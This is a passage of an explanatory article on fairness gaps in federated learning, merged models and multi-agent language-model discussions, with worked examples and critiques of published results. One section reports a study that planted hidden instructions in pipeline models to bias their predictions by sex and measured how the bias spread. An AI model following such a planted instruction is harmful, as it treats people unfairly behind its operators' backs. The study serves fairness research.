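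| How the data was divided | Local | Local with penalty | Global | Global with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men spread evenly | 0.0359 | 0.0062 | 0.0359 | 0.0062 |
| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | 0.0014 | 0.0110 | 0.0431 | 0.0626 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, mostly the rest at the other | 0.1761 | 0.0935 | 0.0317 | 0.0418 |

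The penalty worked well when women and men were spread evenly. In the third case, it nearly halved local disparity but increased global disparity. In the second, it increased both. Local disparity was already close to zero in that case, so the penalty had very little to reduce. It still shouldn't have made local disparity worse, which suggests that chance or the penalty's settings affected the result. The table gives a single value for each case, with no range from repeated runs. The experiment shows that reducing local gaps can increase the global gap, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

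A system can be fair both locally and globally, but this often makes it less accurate. If two branches have no gaps of their own and attract different shares of women and men, the between-part term is zero only when both branches approve the same share of applicants. The lender would have to equalize approval rates even if applicants at one branch were twice as likely to repay as those at the other. With three or more branches, the approval rates can differ as long as their effects on the term cancel out.

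Hamman and Dutta calculate the highest accuracy that any model could reach under given limits on local and global disparity. In one test on artificial data, about 90% of one client's people came from one group, and about 90% of the second client's came from the other. No model with neither kind of disparity could be more than 64% accurate on this data. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to decisions with more than two possible outcomes and uses it to adjust a model's predictions after training. *FedFACT* (2025) lets clients set the two limits separately. In tests on the Adult and COMPAS data, tightening the local limit while keeping the global one fixed reduced accuracy.

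## Federated learning: locally fair training and parameter averaging

Federated learning lets several banks or hospitals train one model together without sharing their records. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the copy's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Even if every client makes its own copy fair, the merged model can be unfair because women and men may be spread unevenly across the clients, like the applicants at the lender's two branches. Averaging parameters can also create a gap between women and men by itself, even if all the clients serve identical populations.

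### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the current model to every client. Each client trains it on private data for a set number of passes and returns the new parameters. The server then takes a weighted average, usually giving each client a weight equal to its share of the records:

New parameters = (n₁/n)θ₁ + (n₂/n)θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)θ_K

Here θ₁ is the first client's set of parameters, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records. Suppose three banks have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records, and after training, one parameter is 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0 in their respective copies. The averaged value is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.24. The server sends the averaged model back and the next round begins. This standard procedure is called FedAvg. Clients often add secure aggregation, which gives the server the sum of their numbers but not the individual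 numbers.

In locally fair training, each client also enforces fairness on its own data before it returns its parameters. For example, a bank might penalize any gap in approval rates between groups, or give more weight to its few borrowers from group B who repaid. This approach is attractive for privacy because no client has to disclose how many of its customers belong to each group or how the model treats them.

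### Two fair thresholds with an unfair average

Suppose two banks use the same credit score, and each bank's model has only one parameter, the threshold for approval. Both banks have the same mix of customers. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In group B, 20% of people score below 0.2, 60% score between 0.2 and 0.5, nobody scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and 20% score above 0.8. One bank sets its threshold at 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

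| Threshold | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first bank) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 (second bank) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 (average) | 50% | 20% |

Each bank's own threshold has an SPD of zero, but the merged model's SPD is −0.30. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 excludes 60% of group B, and raising it to 0.8 excludes nobody else in that group. In group A, each step excludes 30%. If the banks instead averaged their decisions rather than their parameters, by picking one of their two thresholds at random for each applicant, they would approve 50% of each group.

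The example exaggerates the danger in ordinary federated learning. Clients start each round from the same model, so their parameters usually don't move this far apart before the server averages them again. Models that clients train separately from start to finish don't have this protection. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) averaged the parameters of two separately trained networks and found a high error rate at the midpoint. One reason is that two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so the average mixes parameters that have unrelated functions.

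### What the theory covers

Wang and colleagues prove that the global gap is at most the largest local gap plus a term for differences between clients. They see this bound as support for locally fair training when clients are similar. But the theorem's local and global gaps must all come from the same model. In the threshold example, the clients don't differ, yet the merged model has a gap of 30 percentage points at each bank, so the bound is 30 points. The banks would wrongly get zero if they used the gaps of their own models before averaging. To use the bound, clients need to measure the merged model's gap on their own data.

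*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) compares three ways to train a fair classifier. Clients can train fair models separately and average their decisions, combine locally fair training with FedAvg, or pool all their data. The paper proves that averaging decisions sometimes can't remove the gap, however strict each client's fairness limit is. In one example with two clients, the absolute SPD can't fall below about 0.21. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for random selection, which assumes that every member is fair on the same population. A model that is fair among one bank's customers may be unfair among another's.

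Zeng and colleagues also prove that locally fair training with FedAvg can reach a smaller gap than separate training if every client has the same share of each group and their customers differ enough in other ways. When the shares differ, in some cases only pooling the data can close the gap completely. These proofs assume unlimited data. They also assume that federated training always finds the most accurate classifier that meets every client's limit, which leaves out the threshold problem.

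The experiments didn't follow the same order. The table gives the largest difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate, followed by accuracy. FedFB is the paper's own method.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without fairness constraints | 0.153 (82.9%) | 0.167 (65.5%) | 0.026 (89.8%) |
| Separate fair models, decisions averaged | 0.034 (82.5%) | 0.088 (62.0%) | 0.014 (89.2%) |
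| Locally fair training with FedAvg | 0.123 (80.1%) | 0.059 (59.5%) | 0.017 (89.3%) |
| FedFB | 0.028 (80.4%) | 0.086 (60.6%) | 0.000 (88.3%) |
| Fair training on pooled data | 0.010 (81.4%) | 0.036 (61.6%) | 0.000 (88.3%) |

On Adult, averaging the decisions of separate models gave a much smaller gap and higher accuracy than averaging parameters in every round. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an average of fair models may not be fair to anyone, as in the threshold example. Locally fair training still reduced the gap on all three datasets compared with plain FedAvg. The zero gaps for bank marketing are less impressive because about 88.3% of the customers in that dataset turned down the bank's offer, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would have the same accuracy and no gap.

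### How one client's bias reaches the others

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning without fairness constraints. They used US census data with 51 clients, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico, and gave each client 1,000 training records. They compared models that clients trained alone, a model trained on pooled data, and a federated model. The table shows the average gap within each client's own population, measured as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

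| Prediction and groups | Trained alone | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| High income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Joining the federation made the income predictions less fair on average, but it made the other predictions fairer. Chang and Shokri argue that federated training itself can add bias, because the federated income model had larger fairness gaps than a model trained on the pooled data. For sex, however, the difference was 0.021, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled model's gap across five runs (0.030).

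They also found that clients with large original gaps benefited from joining, while those with small gaps tended to lose. Part of this pattern follows from how benefit is defined, as the client's original gap minus its gap under the shared model. Since every client receives the same model, a larger original gap tends to produce a larger benefit.

A different test provides better evidence that bias spreads. In each round, Chang and Shokri recalculated the average without one client's update and measured how the other clients' gaps changed. On the income task, updates from the most biased clients tended to widen the others' gaps, while those from the least biased tended to narrow them. These effects accumulated throughout training.

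For income and sex, they traced the effect to 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters, the ones that multiply the input for a person's sex. Training at a biased client made these parameters larger, and averaging spread part of the increase to every client. Suppose nine of ten equally sized clients have a value of 0.2 for one such parameter and the tenth has 2.2. The average is 0.4, twice the value at the first nine.

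When Chang and Shokri multiplied the 104 parameters by 0.1 after training, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and reduced accuracy to 67%. But shrinking these parameters is close to deleting sex from the model's inputs. If the inputs don't include sex, a model can still infer it from other features, and the parameters it uses to do so may be much harder to find.

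### Adding up the global gap

Clients can work out the global gap without pooling their records if each calculates its contribution to it. For SPD between women and men, client k's contribution is

Fₖ = (women approved at client k)/(all women) − (men approved at client k)/(all men)

where the denominators count people at every client. In the earlier example of a lender with two branches, the first branch contributes 24/100 − 6/100 = +0.18 and the second contributes 12/100 − 48/100 = −0.36. The sum is the lender's SPD of −0.18, although neither branch has a gap of its own.

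Wang and colleagues use these contributions in a method called FedGFT. In its simplest form, each client minimises

its own prediction loss + λ × (sign of the global gap) × Fₖ

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The global gap in the example is negative, so both branches reduce their penalty by approving more women and fewer men. Locally fair training would leave both branches alone.

In 2023 tests on Adult, with ten moderately different clients, FedGFT cut the SPD between white and non-white people from 4.8 percentage points to 0.7. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.9%. Reweighting at each client reduced SPD only to 2.9 points, and it increased the gap in true positive rates from 3.7 points to 6.1. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles, local reweighting had almost no effect on SPD. FedGFT reduced it from 13.6 to 4.9 points and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.7%.

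### FairFed and FedFB

Two methods from 2021 coordinate clients in other ways. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, let each client choose its own way of making its model fairer, and change how much weight the server gives each client. Let Δₖ be the distance between client k's local gap and the global gap. Then

new weight = old weight − β × (Δₖ − average Δ)

and the server rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A higher β makes the weights change faster. Suppose three banks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the global EOD is −0.10, and their local EODs are −0.12, −0.02 and −0.24. The distances are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14, with an average of 0.08. If β is 1, the new weights are 0.56, 0.30 and 0.14.

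The bank with the smallest gap gains no weight in this example, because the rule gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global one, whether or not they are fair. FairFed relies on the clients' own corrections to reduce the gap.

On the most uneven split of Adult, FedAvg had an EOD of −0.174 and an accuracy of 83.5%, while FairFed with local reweighting had an EOD of −0.017 and an accuracy of 83.0%. The best locally fair method without FairFed had an EOD of +0.052. On COMPAS, FairFed's best EOD was +0.037, compared with −0.065 under FedAvg. The paper reports an accuracy loss of 0.3% on both datasets, but its table shows a loss of 1.3 percentage points for that COMPAS result. Each EOD is a signed average over 20 runs, so large gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

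Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested FairFed on data that was already divided among clients. With one client for each US state and Puerto Rico, local reweighting slightly worsened the EOD for income predictions, from −0.062 to −0.066, while FairFed improved it to −0.050. In a study of hospital workers' stress, with three occupational groups as clients, FairFed moved the EOD from −0.199 to 0.004. But its accuracy was only 55.6%, compared with about 53% for predicting "not stressed" for everyone.

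FedFB changes the weight of people instead of clients. For each group, the training loss has one weight for would-be defaulters and another for would-be repayers, and the two always add up to the same total. After a set number of rounds, the server checks which group the model approves more often. With two groups, it then applies this rule:

- in the group with the higher approval rate, increase the weight on defaulters by a fixed step and reduce the weight on repayers by the same amount
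- in the other group, do the reverse

If all the weights start at 0.5, the step is 0.05 and the model approves group A more often, the update raises the weight in the loss for refusing a repayer in group B to 0.55 and lowers it for group A to 0.45. All clients use the same weights in the next round, so even a client with no gap of its own helps correct the global gap. In practice, FedFB estimates the gap from the training losses, because actual approvals don't change smoothly enough for training.

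### Separate limits for local and global gaps

*FedFACT* limits both kinds of gap with adjustable penalties. All clients share one set of penalties for the global gap, and each keeps a private set for its own. A penalty rises in proportion to how far its gap exceeds the limit. When the gap is within the limit, the penalty falls until it reaches zero. The penalties determine how much weight each type of mistake gets in each group. Every client uses these weights to train a shared model and a personal one, then combines the two models' predictions.

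A second version leaves a trained model unchanged and uses the penalties to adjust its scores. For yes-or-no decisions, each client in effect applies a separate threshold to each group. This takes much less computation, but the client must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

In 2025, the researchers compared both versions with the older methods. They divided the data unevenly among clients and set limits of 0.01 on the local and global gaps in approval rates.

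| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: global gap | Adult: largest local gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: global gap | COMPAS: largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| FedFB | 81.9% | 0.075 | 0.117 | 58.1% | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| FedFACT during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
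| FedFACT after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

Adjusting scores after training reduced accuracy on COMPAS by 2.4 percentage points, while FairFed and FedFB reduced it by 10 or more. In tests by Ezzeldin and colleagues, those two methods lost less than two points on COMPAS, but those tests measured EOD and used different splits of the data. On ENEM, the Brazilian exam data, adjusting the scores reduced the global gap from 0.216 to 0.006 and accuracy from 72.5% to 71.2%.

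The local gaps often exceeded the 0.01 limit. The limits apply to the data that clients use for training or adjustment, and gaps are usually larger on new data. The COMPAS test had only two clients and the other tests had five, so that each client would have enough people for a reliable estimate of its local gap. The local limits would be much harder to enforce in a network of 50 small hospitals.

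### What clients reveal, and what happens when a group is missing

All of these methods require clients to share more than locally fair training does.

| | What clients share besides model parameters | If a client has nobody from one group |
|---|---|---|
| FedGFT | Group totals and contributions to the global gap | It still contributes through the other group |
| FairFed | Group totals, contributions to the global gap, accuracy, and distance from the global gap | Its distance from average accuracy replaces Δₖ |
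| FedFB | Figures based on the model's losses for each group and outcome | It still contributes through the other group |
| FedFACT | Adjustments to the global penalty, based on contributions to the global gap | It has no local gap to limit, but still counts towards the global one |

Researchers disagree about how much FedFB reveals about its clients. Ezzeldin and colleagues object that clients must disclose how well the model performs on each of their subgroups. Zeng and colleagues respond to this kind of concern with secure aggregation, which shows the server only the totals. They also found that FedFB still performed well when they rounded each figure to 10 bits. But 10 bits allow 1,024 different values, which is precise enough to reveal a lot about a client with a few hundred customers. Secure aggregation also can't keep two clients' figures private from each other if the server announces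 the total, because each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

When a client's fairness gap cannot be computed, FairFed uses the client's accuracy instead, which is hard to justify. A clinic that treats only women could gain weight because its accuracy is close to average, although accuracy does not measure how the model treats women compared with men. A client with very few members of one group may be worse off than a client with none. If a bank has only three applicants from group B who would repay, one decision changes their approval rate by 33 percentage points. The bank's local gap will often be far from the global one by chance, and FairFed will then reduce the bank's weight. Locally fair training has a similar problem, because the bank would adjust its model to suit three people. Methods that add up clients' contributions are less sensitive, since those three people are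 only a small part of group B's total.

*Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021) considers clients that have data on only some groups. It trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group has the worst results across all clients, rather than using gaps between groups within each client. This protects the worst-off group but doesn't require the groups' results to be equal.

### Group gaps in other merged models

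Developers also merge models outside federated learning, often by adapting copies of one large model to different data and combining the changes. Because the copies start from the same parameters, they are easier to merge than networks trained separately from the start.

In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues adapted the language model LLaMA2-7B to detect hate speech, training a separate copy for each gender or racial subgroup in the data. They subtracted the original model's parameters from each copy's, multiplied the differences by a common factor, and added them all to the original parameters. Compared with one model trained on all the data, the merged model was fairer for five of seven gender subgroups but only three of eight racial subgroups.

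They also added the changes from one subgroup's copy at a time to a model trained on everyone. Changes from the copies for men and for Asian people narrowed the average gaps. Changes from the copy for Native Americans widened them, even though accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues offer a bound on the merged model's SPD that grows as the subgroups' factors move away from 1. They assume in the proof that a model merged in equal proportions has no gap, which is false in the threshold example. They also define that balanced model by dividing the sum of the changes by the number of groups but later omit this division, so the bound doesn't follow as written.

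Merging can also undo harm from adapting a model. *BYOL* (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa and Māori, then merged the adapted models with the original. On English tests of social bias and toxic language, the merged models scored about the same as the original, while the unmerged adapted models did worse. These tests don't measure the models' fairness in Chichewa or Māori.

Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterCorrect*, merged speech recognition models adapted to 18 overlapping groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language. The share of words the system got wrong fell from 7.38% to between 6.38% and 6.77%, depending on the merging method. They then looked for pairs of groups, such as an age group and a first language, whose shared members the system served badly. For each pair, they merged the two groups' models, trained the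 result on speakers who belonged to both, and added the change to the main model.

The best version lowered the error rate to 5.13%. It kept only the largest changes from each group's model, and where some models raised a parameter and others lowered it, it used only the changes in one direction. The average error rate across age groups fell from 7.07% to 4.71%, but the gap between the best and worst age groups was larger than in the original model, and the gap between socioeconomic groups also grew. Most of the other versions that Bravo-Bravo and colleagues tested narrowed the gaps between groups but were less accurate overall.

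## Language models that confer before deciding

Suppose a lender has three language models vote on each loan application. Their first answers determine the result unless the models confer and revise them, in which case the same first answers can lead to either approval or refusal.

Suppose three models first answer yes, no and no about a loan applicant. If every model switches to the majority's answer, the discussion ends in refusal, as a hard vote would. If one model at a time copies another at random until all three agree, the applicant has a one in three chance of approval, as under random selection. If the argument for approval leads the other two models to switch, the applicant gets a loan that a vote would have refused.

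Models can revise their answers differently for different groups. Suppose that for every 100 applicants in each group, the first answers are all yes for 50, all no for 20 and split for 30, with a majority for approval in half of the split cases. A majority vote would approve 65 people in each group. In group A, every discussion ends with the majority's answer, so the lender still approves 65. In group B, 20 of the 30 split cases end in refusal, so the lender approves only 60. The SPD is −0.05, although the first answers follow the same pattern in both groups. A record of how the members' votes overlap is enough to calculate the result of a hard vote, but not to detect this gap.

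### Two formats and a stopping rule

Madigan and colleagues tested two kinds of discussion, using ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral AI. With shared memory, each model reads what the others have written so far. In the study's sample prompt, one model has agreed with another before the third answers, so an early answer can influence later models' first answers. With collective refinement, each model first writes a draft without seeing the others, then revises it after reading all the drafts. In both formats, the prompt tells the models to consider the others' opinions.

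The researchers required unanimity instead of a simple majority to encourage more debate, and nearly every discussion reached it within the five-round limit. Each test on the Adult data took about 2,000 model calls, or roughly four per person. One round with three models takes three calls, so most discussions probably ended after one round.

The models predicted whether 488 people in the Adult data earned over $50,000, and whether 763 people in German Credit were high credit risks. The study tested 12 systems on Adult and eight on German Credit and measured gaps between women and men. Most systems had three different models. Three of the Adult systems had four or five models and used only collective refinement. The table shows the absolute gap in accuracy for three of the Adult systems.

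| Members | Members' own gaps | Shared memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a system's bias from its members' biases. In 12 of their 21 results for Adult, though, counting each format separately, the system's accuracy gap was within the range of its members' gaps. It was larger than every member's in three results and smaller than every member's in six. On average, the system's gap differed from the mean of its members' gaps by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

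The researchers also calculated the percentage change from each member's gap to the system's. On Adult, the median changes were a 3% fall in the accuracy gap, a 12% fall in the false positive rate gap, an 80% fall in the recall gap and a 6% rise in the PPV gap. (Their summary also gives a median fall of 80% in the recall gap on German Credit, but the detailed results imply a fall of about 3%.) The top 5% of changes in the PPV gap on Adult were increases of more than 400%, and the researchers warn that discussion can amplify bias by a factor of ten.

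### Why the percentages get so large

The tenfold increase comes from the third system in the table. Grok 4 had a PPV gap of 0.023 on its own, GPT-4.1 had one of 0.153 and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 0.277. With shared memory, the three together had a gap of 0.256, which is 11 times Grok 4's but smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's. Any system with a gap near the middle of its members' gaps would look alarming when compared with a member whose gap was almost zero.

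The same thing happened on German Credit, where Mistral Nemo had a recall gap of 0.027 and GPT-4o had one of 0.148. Together with GPT-4.1 nano, they had a gap of 0.171. That single result is 533% higher than Mistral Nemo's gap and 16% higher than GPT-4o's.

Percentages also make increases look larger than decreases. A gap can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by any amount, so the distribution would have a long upper tail even if the rises and falls were equally large in percentage points. A lender should look at the change in percentage points first.

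### How much could be chance?

About two thirds of the people in the full Adult dataset are men. If the sample was similar, it had about 325 men and 163 women. With accuracy near 80% for both, the standard error of the accuracy gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2/325 + 0.8 × 0.2/163) = 0.038

A measured gap of 0.136 could therefore easily reflect a true gap anywhere from 0.06 to 0.21.

Comparing a system with one of its members is more precise, because both judge the same people, and only those who get different answers affect the comparison. If the system and the member differ on a share d of each group, the standard error of the change in the gap is about

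√(d/325 + d/163)

This is three percentage points if they differ on 10% of people. The first system's gap was 1.8 to 2.8 points larger than its members' gaps, and the second system's was up to 3.2 points smaller. Either difference could be due to chance.

In the Adult results, only three of the 67 comparisons between a system and a member show the accuracy gap changing by more than six points, or two standard errors. Chance alone would produce about three such changes, although the comparisons overlap too much for an exact test. One of the three is a fall from Grok 4's gap of 0.158, the largest of the ten models. The other two are increases from GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.052, the smallest. A plain vote would probably also have produced a gap between these extremes and the other members' gaps.

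The large fall in the recall gap is even less certain. Only about 11% of women in the full dataset earn over $50,000, so the sample probably included around 18 such women. One changed answer would move women's recall by more than five percentage points. Since every system judged the same people, two or three women could account for much of the fall across many systems. The first system had a recall gap of 0.003 with shared memory and 0.147 with collective refinement, even though its accuracy gap was almost the same in both.

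Madigan and colleagues recommend testing a combined system as a whole, and theory already gives good reasons to do so. But their measurements don't establish whether conferring makes decisions more or less fair. The researchers also tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are much less capable than current ones.

### Comparing discussion with a vote

Madigan and colleagues compared each system with its individual members. This comparison can't isolate the effect of conferring, because a vote by the same three models without discussion could also have a larger or smaller gap than any of them. A natural test would compare the majority of the models' first answers with their decision after discussion.

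Choi, Zhu and Li ran this test for accuracy in *Debate or Vote* (2025). Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| | One copy | Vote on first answers | After two rounds of discussion | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
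| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion was more accurate than discussion for both models. For Qwen, the difference comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of revision. Suppose each copy starts with a 60% chance of answering yes, and this chance carries as much weight as five earlier answers, three yes and two no. The copy then reads five new answers. On average three of them are yes, so its chance of answering yes becomes (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%. The chance may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its average across discussions stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call this a martingale.

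If language models revised their answers this way, discussion would make individual decisions more random but leave each group's average chance of a yes unchanged. But the theorem assumes that a copy weights every answer it reads equally. The result could change if, for example, reasons to refuse influenced models more when the applicant belonged to group B.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for group gaps, although collective refinement already produces the data for it. The models draft their first answers independently, so the majority of the drafts is the vote they would have reached without conferring. A lender could save the drafts and count how many decisions the discussion changes in each direction. If the discussion turns four refusals into approvals and one approval into a refusal per 100 people in group A, and does the reverse in group B, it adds six points to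 the gap. The lender would need a larger sample than Madigan and colleagues used. If discussion changes 10% of decisions, it takes almost 900 people in each group for a three-point change in the gap to equal two standard errors.

### How a small leaning can spread

Models that tend to copy one another can turn a slight preference into a unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the share of models that choose one option minus the share that choose the other. Leaving out the random variation in small groups, the next round gives

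new m = tanh((λzm + h)/T)

Here λ is how strongly a model follows the others, z is the number of others whose answers it reads, and h is its own leaning. T is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes a model's answers more random. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose h/T is 0.1 and λz/T is 2. Starting from an even split, the share of models choosing the favoured option is 55% after one round, then 65%, 80%, 93% and 97%. If λz/T is 0.5, the share levels off at about 60%. Agreement shifts from mild to strong when λz/T is around 1. If the models lean slightly towards approving borderline applicants in group A and equally slightly towards refusing those in group B, five rounds of discussion with λz/T at 2 can turn a gap of 10 points between the groups into one of about 95.

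In one of Okawa's tests, models assigned one set of tasks to a woman and another to a man, such as a support role for Jane and a management role for John. There was no right answer, so any shared preference counted as bias. At low temperatures, the models became nearly unanimous within a few rounds, and higher temperatures weakened the effect. Some of this agreement would occur without discussion, because a lower temperature also makes a single model give its preferred answer more often.

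Using different models together narrowed the range of the final m. In groups of three copies of one model, m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on how strongly Okawa pushed the models towards one option. With one copy each of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Estimates of λ also differed a lot between models. DeepSeek-V3 followed the others most, while the GPT models had negative values, meaning they tended to move away from the others' answers. Madigan and colleagues always combined different models, which may be one reason their systems stayed fairly close to their members.

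### Preferences that single models don't show

In Okawa's equation, a leaning exists before the discussion begins. But Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found shared preferences that didn't appear when they tested the models alone. They ran 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each of the two picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained a point if the letters matched and lost a point otherwise. Each copy's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention that the copy belonged to a larger group.

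The whole group settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds. Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, though each would have won equally often if the letters were interchangeable. With Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this imbalance appeared even though the copies' first choices showed no statistically significant preference.

The preference came from how the copies reacted to earlier rounds. In one test with only the letters M and Q, a copy had played one letter and then the other, failing to match both times. After one such sequence, it chose M 85% of the time. After the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of first choices can't detect this difference because the copy has no earlier rounds to react to.

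A preference for M over Q is a preference between options, and nobody is worse off when the models settle on M. The closest equivalent in lending is a group of models that drifts towards refusing applicants. That would lower approval rates but create a gap between women and men only if the drift were stronger for one of them. Ashery and colleagues' experiment shows that testing a model alone can miss how it will behave in a discussion, but it isn't evidence of demographic bias.

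In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had language models choose which of three people should have priority, for example for an organ transplant. Each model gave each person a probability, and later models read the earlier ones' reasons. As the process continued, the probabilities became more concentrated on one person. In groups of GPT-4o mini, a measure of this concentration doubled by the end, while in groups of DeepSeek-R1 it rose by 20%. In a mixed group, it rose by 44%.

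More concentration doesn't necessarily mean a larger group gap. If the models become very sure about choosing a man in half the cases and a woman in the other half, concentration rises while men and women remain equally likely to be chosen. Li and colleagues also report that the final choices of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 models favoured younger people, women and Black people. This is closer to a group gap, but it doesn't show how much the chain added to the first model's preferences. The prompt told the models to consider age, race and gender, which a lender generally may not do.

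### Passing work along a pipeline

Tests with newer models have mostly used simpler arrangements than a discussion. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which each model passes its work to the next and never gets a reply. The task was to predict which students would fail, using records from two school courses.

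The study compared three pipelines. In the first, one language model makes the prediction. The second adds a model that summarises patterns in the data for the predicting model. The third also adds a conventional statistical predictor and another language model that acts as a judge. If the predicting model and the statistical predictor agree, the pipeline uses the statistical prediction; otherwise, the judge decides.

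The researchers biased a model by adding a hidden instruction to favour female students in borderline cases, or male students in another version. They then measured the change in SPD towards the favoured group, which is the fall in that group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's, compared with the same pipeline without the instruction. For example, if the instruction favours women and the rate falls from 30% to 20% for women and rises from 35% to 38% for men, the change is 0.13. The table shows the results for the mathematics course when the instruction favoured women.

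| | One predicting model, instructed | Full pipeline, sum of the effects of instructing each model separately | Full pipeline, all three instructed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that biased models reinforce each other, producing more bias together than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, the combined effect is larger than the sum only for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and smaller for the other three models. With about 79 students in the test set, the difference for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, so only Gemini 3 provides clear evidence.

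The pipeline's design could explain Gemini 3's result. A biased prediction changes the outcome only if it differs from the statistical predictor's and the judge then chooses it. Biasing either model alone may therefore have little effect, while biasing both has a large one.

The table also shows suppression. For every model except GPT-5.4, the full pipeline shifted outcomes less than a single instructed model did, even when all three of its language models had the instruction. When only the predicting model had the instruction, adding the statistical predictor and the judge to the second pipeline reduced the average shift by 74%. The statistical predictor had no hidden instruction, so the judge could reject a biased prediction that conflicted with it, which limited the shift. But deliberate instructions are a harsher test than models' existing biases and may spread differently.

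### A panel inside one model

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested a substitute for discussion that needs less computation, using several Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. In a single response, one model played both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then decided. Each applicant's profile appeared in six versions, identical except for a name that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

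In hiring, Claude Haiku's highest and lowest scores for the same profile differed by an average of 11.6 points out of 100 when it decided directly, and by 11.0 with the panel. Chance alone would spread six scores by about this much, judging by how Haiku's scores changed when it judged the same version again, so these gaps need not reflect differences between groups. The results for Claude Sonnet and Claude Fable were similar, with smaller spreads, and the panel didn't consistently increase them.

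An earlier draft of the study reported substantial bias because it compared the range of six scores with the difference between two repeated scores. For random scores that follow a bell curve, the average range of six is 2.25 times the average difference between two. The draft's ratio of about 2.4 therefore came almost entirely from comparing six scores with two, rather than from bias.

A separate test did find small but consistent differences in hiring. They appeared in two of the tests with direct decisions and two with the panel. In all four, names that suggested a white man scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The panel therefore had no clear effect on them either. The study used only 24 hiring profiles, so it could have missed a modest effect. Also, a model that writes both sides of an argument may not respond as separate models would.

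## Correcting the combined output and choosing the members' weights

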